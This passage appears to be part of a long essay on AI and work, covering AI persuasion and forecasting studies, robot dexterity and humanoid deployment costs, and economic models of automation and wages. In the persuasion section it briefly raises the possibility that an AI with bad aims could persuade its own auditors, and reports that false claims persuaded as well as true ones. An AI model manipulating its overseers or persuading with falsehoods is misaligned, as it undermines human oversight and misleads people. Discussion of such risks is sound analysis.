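The prediction about persuasion remains untested. The debaters and canvassers were trained humans, as it requires, but its condition about self-interest was not met. People lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy in a survey, and they often give a pound to charity willingly. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this objection to an earlier study, in which the stake was £20. The effects also faded. After five to ten months, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered again, and its effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months.

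However, the study weakens the reasons behind the prediction. In this setting the best human persuaders were clearly not near the limit, and speed mattered a great deal. AI beat the debaters by doing the same things faster, without any secret technique. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to roughly human length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters vanished. The more checkable claims a persuader made, the more opinions moved, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

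The experiments didn't test people working with AI, since the researchers had disabled copying and pasting. A debater who pasted in AI's replies would presumably have matched it, much as the chess player does. More worryingly, an AI system with bad aims could use persuasion on its auditors, a possibility Hackenburg and colleagues mention. The participants were poor at noticing falsehoods, and whether they thought a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false. But they were paid volunteers discussing public policy, and trained auditors who expect deception might do better.

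The prediction about forecasting is now closer to being tested. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs finished second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours on it. But the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and the AI didn't have to beat a team of trained forecasters. The questions also covered far more than geopolitics, including the price of oil and the spread of a virus.

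A tournament that Metaculus ran in early 2026 fits the prediction better, because it did include a team. The organisers compared the combined forecasts of ten professionals with those of leading bots on 99 questions. The professionals won very narrowly, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The bots' average score against them was −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), where zero means equal performance. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots had scored −20.03. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot. These questions too were on mixed subjects, so a strict test on geopolitics is still missing.

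In July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* claimed a similar result against superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this benchmark compares new AI systems with human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment has an interest in the reputation of superforecasters, but the objection is fair. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) is also cautious, although its author works with an AI forecasting company. It compares AI's recent tournament successes to exhibition matches. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, experts think AI is still worse than the top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash.

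The gap between the bots and the professionals nearly closed within a year, but the bots have not outperformed them, so the forecasting prediction has held so far. Even if it continues to hold, that would do little for human forecasters. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At those prices, many customers would accept a slightly worse forecast.

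## How close robots are to doing human physical work

Of the machines in a modern factory, the industrial robot arm is the most like a very strong hammer. It lifts car bodies and welds the same seam thousands of times with hardly any variation, and it has exceeded people in strength, speed and precision for decades. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the number of industrial robots in use reached 5 million in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. The world average is now 152 robots for every 10,000 employees (International Federation of Robotics, 2026).

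Most of these arms are kept under control in ways familiar from ordinary tools. An arm is usually bolted to the floor and repeats a programmed path, so people know where it will go. Many arms are so large and fast that companies have to fence them off from workers, as Associated Press' *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet* (2026) explains. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, revised in 2025, covers both the robot and the installation around it. Typically, opening the gate in the fence stops the arm. When a technician has to guide the arm from inside the fence, it moves at no more than 250 millimetres a second, and she holds a switch that stops it if she lets go or clenches her hand in panic. Where people share the space with an arm, sensors can slow and stop it as someone approaches, or the installer can limit its force so that a bump does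 not injure anyone.

None of this depends on an alert supervisor, so the industrial arm is a good example for people who think control is a matter of engineering. But the fence works because a conveyor belt brings the work to the arm. Premise 2 of the replacement argument is about a robot that could also do the worker's part of the job, and much of that work is done around other people.

### What people find easy

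A kitchen porter uses very little strength to unload a dishwasher. He relies on touch to hold a wet glass firmly enough not to drop it and gently enough not to break it. He spots a fork half hidden under a plate, leans over the open door without falling, and puts the heavy pans away first because they go at the back of the cupboard. When a cup handle catches on the rack, he wiggles it free. He can do this all evening without help.

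The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move about. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, for example, beat him at the game but could not have picked up a piece. Moravec's explanation was that animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined these skills so thoroughly that people do not notice how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people find it hard because they are not very good at it.

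Part of Moravec's observation is now out of date. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks, the robot maker who called AI a tool in 2014, agrees that machines that learn from examples have transformed speech and image recognition. Cars now carry passengers through cities with nobody in the driver's seat, although people monitor them remotely and sometimes step in.

Robot hands have improved much less. Brooks writes that the most common kind is still two parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s. One German supplier sells more than 1,000 varieties of it. He says nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial work. His colleague Benjie Holson has proposed fifteen challenges for humanoid robots, all of which any eight-year-old could do. They include hanging up a shirt that has a sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut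 butter off the robot's own hand.

### From a camera image to a movement

The newest robots learn their movements from examples instead of following a programmed path. They usually run a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. A well-documented example is π0, which the company Physical Intelligence described in 2024. If someone tells a two-armed robot running π0 to fold a towel, the model uses that instruction and the robot's camera images to direct its arms.

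1. Cameras above the table and on the robot's wrists take pictures, and the robot reads the angles of its own joints.
2. A network that has already learned from images and text on the web turns the pictures and the instruction into numbers. Because of that earlier training, it can connect the word "towel" with the right part of the picture.
3. A smaller network starts from random movements and corrects them in ten rounds until they resemble what people did in similar situations. This produces a plan of 50 small movements, each a set of targets for the joints.
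4. The motors carry out the first 25 movements, which takes half a second. The cameras then take new pictures, and the cycle starts again.

Most of the examples came from people operating robots by remote control. Physical Intelligence used about 10,000 hours of these recordings, covering 68 tasks on seven robot configurations. Collecting them is much more expensive than collecting text for a chatbot. Holson describes operators recording the same 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times. To avoid this, Tesla and the robot company Figure have turned to video of people doing chores.

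π0 also gets no signal from touch. It can fold a towel without one, because a camera can show whether the gripper has hold of the cloth and an error of a centimetre or two does little harm. The porter's wet glass is harder, since a picture does not show how firmly he is holding it.

### Success rates

These models have performed much worse in independent tests than in company videos. In 2025, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested a version of π0 in their own laboratory in more than 300 trials. The robot often made sensible movements towards objects it had never seen, which earlier systems could rarely do. But it completed most simple tasks less than half the time, and it sometimes froze partway through.

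Stanford researchers organised the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, which set 50 long household tasks in a realistic simulation. Entrants could train their systems on 10,000 demonstrations by human operators. The winning team of Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak scored 26%, including credit for partly finished tasks. A simulated robot never wears out, so a real one might well do worse. But this result is about a year old, and robots in late 2026 are probably better.

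Companies report much better results on narrower jobs. Physical Intelligence announced in November 2025 that a newer model had made espresso drinks for 13 hours. This model also learned from its own attempts and from people who stepped in to correct it, which gave it practice at recovering from mistakes. The company said this training more than doubled the work done per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failures.

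Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) lists other company results, including an eight-hour trial in which a robot called the G2 completed 2,283 tasks without an error while making part of a seat belt. If the tasks were independent and conditions stayed the same, a run that long makes a failure rate above about 0.13% unlikely. The trial provides almost no evidence about how the G2 would handle a different part or a box left in its way.

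A success rate also can't be judged without knowing how many attempts the robots make per hour. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes about a dozen humanoid robots that load parts in a Chinese bearing factory. In a year they ran for around 1,000 hours and handled over 60,000 parts, with a success rate above 98%. If the hours are a total for the group, a 2% failure rate would mean 1,200 failed attempts, or about one for every 50 minutes a robot runs. The robots may correct many of these by trying again, but if each failure required a worker, someone would have to stay nearby all day.

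Some demonstrations involve much less autonomy than they appear to. In October 2025, when the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot called NEO, Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* watched it fetch water and put a few dishes into a dishwasher, very slowly, while a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled it. The demonstration showed that someone could do housework through NEO's body from another room, but it provided no evidence that a robot could supply the operator's perception and judgment, as premise 2 requires. 1X planned to use such operators for chores NEO had not yet learned.

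### Humanoids at work

A *humanoid* is a robot shaped roughly like a person, and its makers hope it can work in places built for people. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports an estimate by Counterpoint Research that companies shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026. Five Chinese firms supplied 85% of those shipped in the third quarter.

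Shipment figures do not measure how much work the robots do. Counterpoint attributes most of the growth to shops, amusement parks and public transport, where robots often greet or guide visitors, and describes their use in factories and warehouses as mainly experimental. HSBC analyst Helen Fang, quoted by Nexithon Technologies, attributes about half of Chinese demand to factories. Both accounts could be true if many factories are buying robots to try them out. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimated that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide in 2025 but only a few thousand were working.

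The best-documented case in a warehouse is Digit, a robot made by the American company Agility Robotics. It has birdlike legs and grippers for hands, and mostly carries plastic bins called totes. Since 2024, Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes at a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO. Agility lists three of the robots there. GXO has confirmed the total, but neither company has published how many hours the work took or how often a person had to help.

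Other sites also have few robots. Agility counts eight Digits at the parts maker Schaeffler, while Schaeffler has twice said three. Toyota's Canadian factories ordered seven, and three of those were being installed in April. Agility reports over 65,000 operating hours across nine customer sites (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*).

Stretch, a Boston Dynamics robot much less humanlike than Digit, is an arm on a wheeled base that unloads boxes from trucks and containers. The company says its Stretch robots have unloaded 50 million boxes and now handle about 800,000 a week (Robotics & Automation News, *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes*, 2026). At that rate, they unload more boxes in a day than the total number of totes GXO has reported for Digit in over two years. The fleets differ in size and do different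 jobs, so this isn't a direct comparison of the two robots. But it suggests that machines designed for one kind of job still do most of robots' physical work.

Larger humanoid deployments are planned, but they are conditional. GXO and the robot maker Apptronik intend to install up to 1,000 robots over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Agility advertises more than $300 million in orders for its next model. GeekWire found in the fine print that the orders came from one unnamed customer, whose three-year contract for 1,000 robots depends on Agility meeting certain milestones.

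The humanoids in the bearing factory take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, while a skilled worker takes about 15 and a fixed arm as little as 10. Makers of humanoids argue that a robot that changes jobs easily can be worth having even if it is worse at each job. City News Service explains that small factories often switch products, and someone then has to adapt a fixed arm to the new job. Yet the humanoids needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily, so changing jobs is not yet easy for them either.

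### Brooks's objections

Brooks published his essay on 26 September 2025 (Edwards, 2025, *Rodney Brooks says humanoid robots matching human skills is 'pure fantasy'*). He argues that today's humanoids will not become dexterous, however much companies spend on training them. He has a commercial interest in the question, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment. He has also been building robots, including humanoids, for more than thirty years.

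His main argument is that robots lack the right data about touch. Machines learned to recognise speech and images from huge collections of examples, but engineers had first worked out how to record sound and pictures and which features mattered, drawing on a century of experience with telephones and cameras. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, transmit it and play it back. A robot company can therefore collect millions of videos of hands at work and still miss much of the touch information that guides their movements.

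The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, including around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long, even though she could see normally and still had feeling in the rest of her hand.

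Figure answers that a humanoid sees and moves much as people do, so it can learn directly from videos of everyday life. Its chief executive prefers one general robot that does millions of tasks to millions of specialised ones. Readers of Brooks's essay offered a better objection. They pointed out that sceptics used to think no computer could master language from text alone, without experience of the things words refer to, but LLMs did. Perhaps enough video could similarly make up for the missing sense of touch.

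It might, but the same reader saw a weak point in the comparison. The internet already held an enormous amount of text, and no equivalent stock of data on dexterity exists. Brooks told another reader that he was ruling out only the plan to rely on ordinary video, not other kinds of sensor. This makes his claim more modest than the title of his essay, and recent progress is compatible with it. City News Service's *Robots, No Longer Just Dancing Gimmicks, Penetrate Factory Floors* describes robotic arms that already plug memory cards into servers at one factory in Shanghai. The company demonstrated the same skill with an arm that adjusts its movements by sensing force as well as by sight.

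Brooks also objects that walking humanoids are unsafe to be near. They use powerful motors to stay upright, and if one falls, its metal legs can swing hard into anyone nearby. Larger robots are much more dangerous, because a robot twice as tall as another of the same shape has eight times the mass and, by Brooks's reckoning, needs at least eight times the energy to keep its balance. He advises people to stay 3 metres away from a full-size walking robot.

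Cutting the power, the simplest means of control, normally leaves an industrial arm standing still, but a two-legged robot that loses power falls over. Agility says its next model, Digit 5, will detect people nearby and move around them, stop or sit down, and that a separate safety controller will trigger the response. techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* reports that the company is also helping to write ISO 25785-1, an international safety standard for humanoids. In a reply under Brooks's essay, someone who appears to work for Agility pointed out that fenced work areas are normal in robotics, so humanoids can use them in the meantime. This is reasonable, but a humanoid confined to a fenced area loses much of its advantage over an arm.

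In Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), Brooks calls Elon Musk's vision of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure fantasy thinking". Even if he is right, workers could still lose their jobs to robots, because an employer who wants a truck unloaded does not need a machine that can also hang up a shirt. Brooks expects that in fifteen years there will be many robots with wheels, grippers and varying numbers of arms, each suited to a specialised job that people can do, and that the public will still call them humanoids.

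### What an hour of robot work costs

Agility's prices for Digit 5 make it possible to compare a real product with the $17.50 an hour below which a robot was cheaper than a worker in the 10-hour example. According to Crowe, a buyer would pay about $200,000 for the robot, $20,000 to have it installed and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. Agility assumes that it will last five years. The total is

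$200,000 + $20,000 + 5 × $36,000 = $400,000,

or $80,000 a year. A customer could instead rent it for $8,500 a month plus a $25,000 installation fee, which comes to $535,000 over five years, or $107,000 a year. The cost per hour then depends on how long the robot works:

| Use | Hours a year | Bought | Rented |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shift, five days a week | 2,080 | $38.46 | $51.44 |
| Two shifts, five days a week | 4,160 | $19.23 | $25.72 |
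| 20 hours a day, every day | 7,300 | $10.96 | $14.66 |

A robot that works one shift is far too expensive, and a purchased one still costs slightly more than $17.50 an hour if it works two. To get below that, it would have to work about 4,570 hours a year, or twelve and a half hours every day. Agility says Digit 5 will work more than 20 hours a day, because its battery runs for 90 minutes and recharges in nine, but the extra hours are no help in a warehouse that closes at night.

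Cheaper hardware would lower the cost of robot work only so far, because software and maintenance also cost money. Brooks, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), thinks that robots that do heavy work might "perhaps" become four times cheaper, since motors and metal limbs cannot keep shrinking as computer chips did. If Digit's price fell from $200,000 to $50,000 and nothing else changed, an hour on a single shift would still cost $24, including $17.31 for software and maintenance. Agility hopes for a larger reduction in parts costs, from about $150,000 per robot to $30,000 once it builds 10,000 a year, according to *Agility Robotics*, an investor's analysis of the company's filings (Sankar, 2026).

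The table's assumptions also favour the robot. It assumes that the robot lasts five years, but Agility wrote $2.8 million off the value of its equipment in 2025, which Sankar interprets as older robots wearing out or becoming obsolete early. If Digit 5 lasted three years, even a purchased one that worked 20 hours a day would cost about $15 an hour. The threshold assumes that a worker costs $30 an hour. Sankar puts American warehouse labour at $24 to $28, which would lower the threshold to between $14 and $16.33.

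Speed matters even more. The robot in the 10-hour example kept up with the tools for most of the job. If a robot took two and a half times as long as a person over the whole job, as the robots in the bearing factory do, it would have to cost less than $12 an hour to compete with a worker who costs $30 an hour. Agility has not published how fast Digit works. Supervision also lowers the limit, which was $10 an hour in the example with one person watching four robots. No arrangement in the table meets that limit.

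These costs are for Digit 5, which is not yet on general sale. Agility had built about ten by November 2026 and expects to sell it widely by the end of 2027. Nexithon Technologies, citing *Forbes*, reports that GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, said the company had not yet earned a return on its humanoids and expected one in a couple of years.

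## Whether machines add to human labour or replace it

Premise 4 of the replacement argument is that employers will use a machine if it costs less than the worker. This is fairly likely to hold in the long run, though firms can be slow to change. Narayanan and Kapoor recall in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that electric motors brought factory owners little benefit for nearly forty years, until the owners redesigned their factories around production lines. Premise 5, that people then lose work and income, is much less certain. Replacing a worker lowers the cost of a product, and the effect on workers overall depends on what customers do with the savings and what else people can do for a living.

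### How automation changes the demand for workers

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a list of tasks, each done by people or machines. When a firm automates a task, people lose that work, which is called the displacement effect. The product also becomes cheaper, so customers buy more of it or spend the savings elsewhere, and this raises demand for the tasks people still do. Firms also create new tasks that people do better than machines, which is called the reinstatement effect. Employment and wages rise or fall depending on the balance of these effects.

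Suppose preparing a set of accounts takes a clerk 4 hours at $20 an hour, or $80. A machine then takes over half the work for $10, so the accounts cost

2 × $20 + $10 = $50.

Suppose a machine cuts the time clerks need for a set of accounts from 4 hours to 2. If customers respond by ordering 50% more sets, the firm needs 1.5 × 2 = 3 hours of clerks' time for every 4 it needed before. Orders would have to double for the clerks to keep all their hours. But if customers also start paying for a forecast with each set, and each forecast takes an analyst an hour, the firm needs another 1.5 hours of analysts' time. Total human work then rises to 4.5 hours for every 4 before, with the machine acting as a substitute for the clerks and a complement to the analysts.

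If the machine cost $38 instead of $10, the accounts would cost $78. Few customers would order more to save $2, yet the clerks would still lose nearly half their hours. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so technologies" because they are good enough to replace people but barely lower costs. The $17-an-hour robot in the 10-hour example was one of these. It saved the employer $2.40 a job and replaced all of the worker's hours. So workers may have more to fear from a machine that lowers costs slightly than from one that lowers them a lot, at least while there are other tasks for them to do.

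Acemoglu and Restrepo used American industry data to estimate how much automation reduced the demand for labour and how much new tasks raised it. Between 1947 and 1987, automation reduced demand by about 0.48% a year and new tasks raised it by about 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017, automation reduced it by 0.70% a year and new tasks raised it by only 0.35%. Nobody counts tasks directly, so they inferred these figures from changes in the share of each industry's income that went to workers. If these estimates are roughly right, new tasks made up for nearly all of the loss in the first forty years but only half of it in the next thirty, so no law of economics guarantees that new tasks will make up for automation.

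### Computers, bookkeepers and radiologists

"Computer" was once a job title, and machines that calculate ended the job, although supporters of the tool argument say that nobody fears a calculator. In *When Computers Were Human* (2005), the historian David Alan Grier follows the occupation from the astronomers who predicted the return of Halley's comet in the 1750s to the Mathematical Tables Project. The project gave work to unemployed New Yorkers from 1938 and had about 450 human computers at its height. Its planners split the mathematics into such small steps that some workers only added and others only subtracted.

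Mechanical calculators helped human computers at first. A person with a desk calculator could do many more sums, and armies and observatories wanted more sums than ever. In the Second World War, someone with a desk calculator still needed about 20 hours to work out the path of one shell. ENIAC, an electronic computer completed in 1945, did it in 30 seconds, without anyone having to carry results from one step to the next. The machine also created new tasks, and six of the women who had done such sums by hand became its first programmers. But the job of human computer had practically disappeared by the 1970s.

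An accountant has little reason to fear a calculator because arithmetic is only one step in her work, but human computers were paid only for arithmetic. Whether a calculating machine helped or replaced workers therefore depended on what else they were paid to do and whether the machine still needed someone to link one calculation to the next.

VisiCalc, the first successful spreadsheet program for personal computers, went on sale in 1979, and clerks no longer had to recalculate a whole page by hand after changing one figure. In 2015 the American radio programme *Planet Money* counted 400,000 fewer bookkeepers and accounting clerks in the United States than in 1980, and 600,000 more accountants. Once managers could easily work out what would happen if prices rose by 2%, they asked such questions much more often. The count doesn't separate the effect of spreadsheets from the effects of economic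 growth and other software, or show that the clerks became accountants, a job that usually requires a degree.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang gave a more recent example in 2026, when he argued that the number of radiologists had grown after AI entered their work, although people had expected AI to wipe out the profession. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they could within five years. Burleigh (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO says that AI agents will make workers busier than ever* that Huang explains such cases by distinguishing the purpose of a job from the tasks and tools used to do it. A radiologist's purpose is to help diagnose patients, and reading scans is one of the tasks.

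He is broadly right about radiologists in the United States. In a 2025 *Works in Progress* article, Deena Mousa reported that American hospitals had offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology that year and that radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. She cited a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They also talked to patients and other doctors, supervised scans and taught. Most radiology AI systems could each detect only a few conditions, and regulators and insurers generally still required a doctor to make the final reading.

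This doesn't show that AI caused the growth. An ageing population needs more scans, and the number of radiologists depends heavily on how many training places hospitals offer. American hospitals also haven't tested what would happen if AI were able and legally allowed to read most scans without a doctor. The radiologists of 2026 may eventually be replaced, as human computers were some time after they received desk calculators, or their other tasks may protect them for good.

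Huang also told an audience at Stanford that people were unlikely to lose their jobs to AI and more likely to lose them "to somebody who uses AI", according to Angelo (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says you won't lose your job to AI*. But if one person using AI can do the work of three and customers don't want more of it, two of the three will lose their jobs. This would happen even if all three followed Huang's advice that everyone should use AI, although the advice may help any one of them to be the person who stays.

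### What happened to horses

The economist Wassily Leontief gave the best-known example of machines replacing a worker, the horse. In 1983 he warned that people's role in production was bound to diminish, just as tractors had first reduced and then eliminated the role of horses on farms.

New technology raised the demand for horses for a long time before it replaced them. In a 2015 essay, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee noted that the United States had more than 21 million horses and mules in 1900, about six times as many as in 1840, even though railways had spread across the country. Trains took over long journeys but brought more goods to the stations, and horses hauled them the rest of the way. Then the combustion engine took over the short journeys and the ploughing, and by 1960 about 3 million horses and mules were left. The earlier rise in demand was no evidence that it would last,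 because it depended on machines being unable to do the rest of the work.

Something similar seems to have happened to bank tellers. The economist David Autor's *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015) reports that the number of American cash machines quadrupled between 1995 and 2010, while the number of tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. Each branch needed fewer tellers, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Tellers also spent more of their time selling loans and credit cards. But teller numbers have fallen a good deal since then, as customers moved to banking by phone and computer.

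Autor expects people to keep their jobs mainly because most work needs many inputs. If a machine does some of them better, the rest become more valuable, just as the person's own steps came to matter more in the 10-hour example. People had kept the tasks that call for common sense, flexibility and judgment. As they grew richer, they also bought more, including things nobody had sold before. Farming employed 41% of American workers in 1900 and 2% in 2000, but this decline did not leave 39% of workers unemployed.

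When engines began pulling loads more cheaply than horses, horses could not learn the new jobs that railways created. People can switch from farming to selling insurance because their abilities are general, which explains why two centuries of machines have not left most people without work. But this generality protects people only against machines that are less general than they are, and the replacement argument concerns machines that could learn the new jobs too.

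The economic historian Gregory Clark writes in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that there was always a wage at which every horse could have stayed in work, but it was too low to pay for the horse's feed. A worker can therefore have a job and still not earn enough to live on.

### If machines could do every task

Economists have begun to work out what would happen if machines could do every task that people can. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) break work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs for each. Adding numbers needs very little, while walking over rough ground needs a great deal. As technology improves, machines can do tasks that need more computation. Korinek and Suh assume that the economy needs all the tasks and that doing more of one task does little to make up for doing less of another.

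Their equations are easier to follow with small numbers. Let people supply 1 unit of work and machines supply K units, and let s be the share of tasks that machines can do. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output is

Y = 1 ÷ [s²/K + (1 − s)²]

and the wage, which is what a little more human work would add to output, is

w = [(1 − s) × Y]².

These formulas hold until s reaches K ÷ (K + 1). Beyond that point, output stays at K + 1 and the wage stays at 1.

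| Share of tasks machines can do | Output with K = 3 | Wage with K = 3 | Output with K = 9 | Wage with K = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 1.71 | 1.65 | 1.76 | 1.73 |
| 50% | 3 | 2.25 | 3.6 | 3.24 |
| 75% | 4 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 90% | 4 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 100% | 4 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

With K = 3, automation first more than doubles the wage and then takes away the whole gain. The wage is back where it started once machines can do 75% of tasks, even though the other 25% still need people, because people are no longer scarce in those tasks. If machines learn to do any more, some people have to work at tasks that machines can also do. Since workers are interchangeable in this model, everyone then earns only what a machine earns. The model therefore shows that wages can fall even if some jobs always need a person.

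The columns for K = 9 show that the wage can recover if there are more machines. When machines can do 75% of tasks, tripling their number raises the wage from 1 to 4, because the extra machines produce more of everything else and labour becomes scarce again in the tasks that only people can do. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. In the short run, workers do better if owners build more machines of the existing kinds than if engineers enable the same number of machines to do new tasks.

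In the long run, wages depend on whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. If there is none, and enough very complex tasks remain, wages can rise forever. If there is a limit, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse, however much people save. Korinek and Suh simulated both cases. In their business-as-usual scenario, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each period, and output and wages grow about as they have over the past century. In two other scenarios, machines can do every task within 20 years or within 5. Output then grows up to ten times as fast, but wages collapse as full automation approaches. In a fourth scenario, AI quickly automates many tasks but leaves a long tail of hard ones, so wages collapse and later recover.

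One argument for a limit is that the human brain can only do so much computation. But computing power may not be the only obstacle to automation. Earlier evidence on robot hands suggests that machines lack data about touch, and nobody knows how much computing power would make up for that. People may also refuse to hand over some jobs, such as those of judges and priests. Korinek and Suh find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing even when machines can do everything. Slowing automation would also help workers, but the economy would lose a growing share of its potential output.

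*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that machines can do all work given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. It separates bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which people value but could manage with less of. Producing energy and food would be bottleneck work, and live music might be supplementary. In the paper's model, machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work, while some supplementary work may still be done only by people.

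Wages in this economy do not fall to zero, but they stop rising with output. Employers will pay a person up to the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, since it could do something else useful, but they will not pay more. This ceiling applies even to supplementary work that machines never take over. If musicians, for example, charged more than a machine would cost, customers would switch to the machine.

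Labour's share of income then shrinks towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers together managed about 10^21 in 2023. On those figures, the computers matched between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, so human thinking was still far more plentiful than machine computation. But some estimates put the long-run limit on computing power at 10^54 operations a second. Eight billion brains at the higher rate would supply less than one part in 10^26 of that.

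Restrepo also proves that workers as a group end up earning at least as much as before the transition, because they could otherwise set up a zone without AI and go on living as they used to. "Before" here refers to an economy in which computers do no work at all. In the table above, the wage at full automation likewise equals the wage with no machines, but it is less than half of what workers earned in between. So the theorem is compatible with a large fall from today's wages. It also concerns workers' total earnings, so some workers could lose while others gain.

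The speed of the change depends on what is in short supply. If machines can do the work but computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful and firms are waiting for better programs, each breakthrough can suddenly cut the pay of one group of workers. Restrepo takes his title from the idea that hardly anyone in his imagined economy would notice if half the workers stopped working, whereas today's economy would collapse.

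### The argument from comparative advantage

A common reply is that people will still have work even if machines are better at everything. The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making every product, because each can specialise in the products it gives up least to make. The economics writer Noah Smith applied this argument to AI in 2024.

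Suppose a robot can make 10 units of good A or 5 units of good B in an hour, and a person can make 2 units of either. The robot is better at both. But to make one unit of B the robot gives up 2 units of A, while the person gives up only 1. If the person spends an hour making 2 units of B, the robot doesn't have to, which saves it

2 ÷ 5 = 0.4 hours,

and in that time it can make 4 more units of A. The person could have made only 2 units of A in the hour. Both sides can therefore gain if the person makes B, and Ricardo's reply is correct that there is still work for the person to do.

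By the same calculation, nobody would pay the person more for an hour's work than the price of 0.4 robot-hours, since a robot could make the same 2 units of B in that time. If a robot-hour costs $10, the person can earn at most $4 an hour. If it falls to $1, the limit is 40 cents. If people alone make more B than customers want at the price robots could make it for, the price of B drops below that, and an hour of their work could be worth as little as 0.2 robot-hours, which is what they would earn making A.

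If robots make everything a person buys, a wage of 40 cents an hour can buy as much as $4 did before robots became cheaper. When a robot-hour costs $10, a unit of A costs $1 and a unit of B costs $2, so $4 buys 4 units of A or 2 of B. When a robot-hour costs $1, those prices fall to 10 and 20 cents, so 40 cents buys the same amounts. But the lower wage buys less of anything robots don't make cheaper, such as land. A room at $20 a night takes 5 hours' work at the higher wage and 50 at the lower one. Cheap robots might even push the rent up, because their owners also need land for factories and power stations. Clark's horses also faced competition for land, since the fields that grew their feed could grow food for people.

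These numbers change if robots stay scarce. An hour of robot time is then worth whatever the highest bidder will pay, however little the robot cost to build. If that is $100, the person can earn up to $40 an hour making B. Smith's optimism relies on this scarcity, because he expects computing power to remain limited and to have more valuable uses than most of the jobs people do. Restrepo's pessimism about labour's share relies on the opposite assumption. He points out that Ricardo's argument never required both countries to specialise. If one country is large enough, it makes both goods itself and sets their prices, and the small country has to accept them.

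So comparative advantage answers the claim that people will have nothing useful to do, but not premise 5, which is partly about income. How well people could live on their remaining work depends mainly on the number of robots, the price of land and energy, and whether people have income besides wages.

### Employment since ChatGPT

The models describe economies that do not yet exist, but AI has been in wide use since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The most detailed American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The records cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen ranked occupations by how many of their tasks an LLM could plausibly take on and divided them into five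 groups.

They found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and it grew by about 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But workers aged 22 to 25 had a very different experience. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. It was therefore

1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 19%

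below where it would have been if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed jobs. The same measure had shown a gap of 15% a year earlier. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

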